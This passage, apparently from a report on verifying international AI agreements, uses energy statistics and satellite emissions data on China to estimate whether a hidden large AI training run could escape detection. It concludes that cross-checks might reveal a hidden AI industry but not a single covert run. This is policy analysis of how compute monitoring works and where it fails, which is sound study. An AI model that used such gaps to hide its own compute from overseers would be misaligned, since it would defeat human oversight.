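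The IEA's guideline allows a gap of about 100 TWh in China's electricity balance, enough to run 11 sites of 1 GW for a year. H100s at those sites could perform about 10²⁹ operations in that time, a hundred times the reported training compute of GPT-6 Astra.

Satellite measurements of emissions were coarser still. Given the uncertainties, Akimoto and colleagues thought that the provinces' 25 per cent increase might be compatible with the 50 per cent that the satellite recorded, but they rejected the IEA's 15 per cent. If all the series started from the same level, the method could detect a final figure that was 23 per cent too low, but not one that was 17 per cent too low.

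Harack and colleagues expect methods that need no cooperation to show only the "broad shape" of another state's activities, such as its investment in computing and power. These numbers fit that description, since cross-checks in a large state might expose a hidden AI industry but not a hidden training run. A small country that imports its fuel and shares power lines with its neighbours has less freedom to lie, because other countries also record many of the same figures. Even then, the foreign records would show only how much energy arrived, not which building used it.
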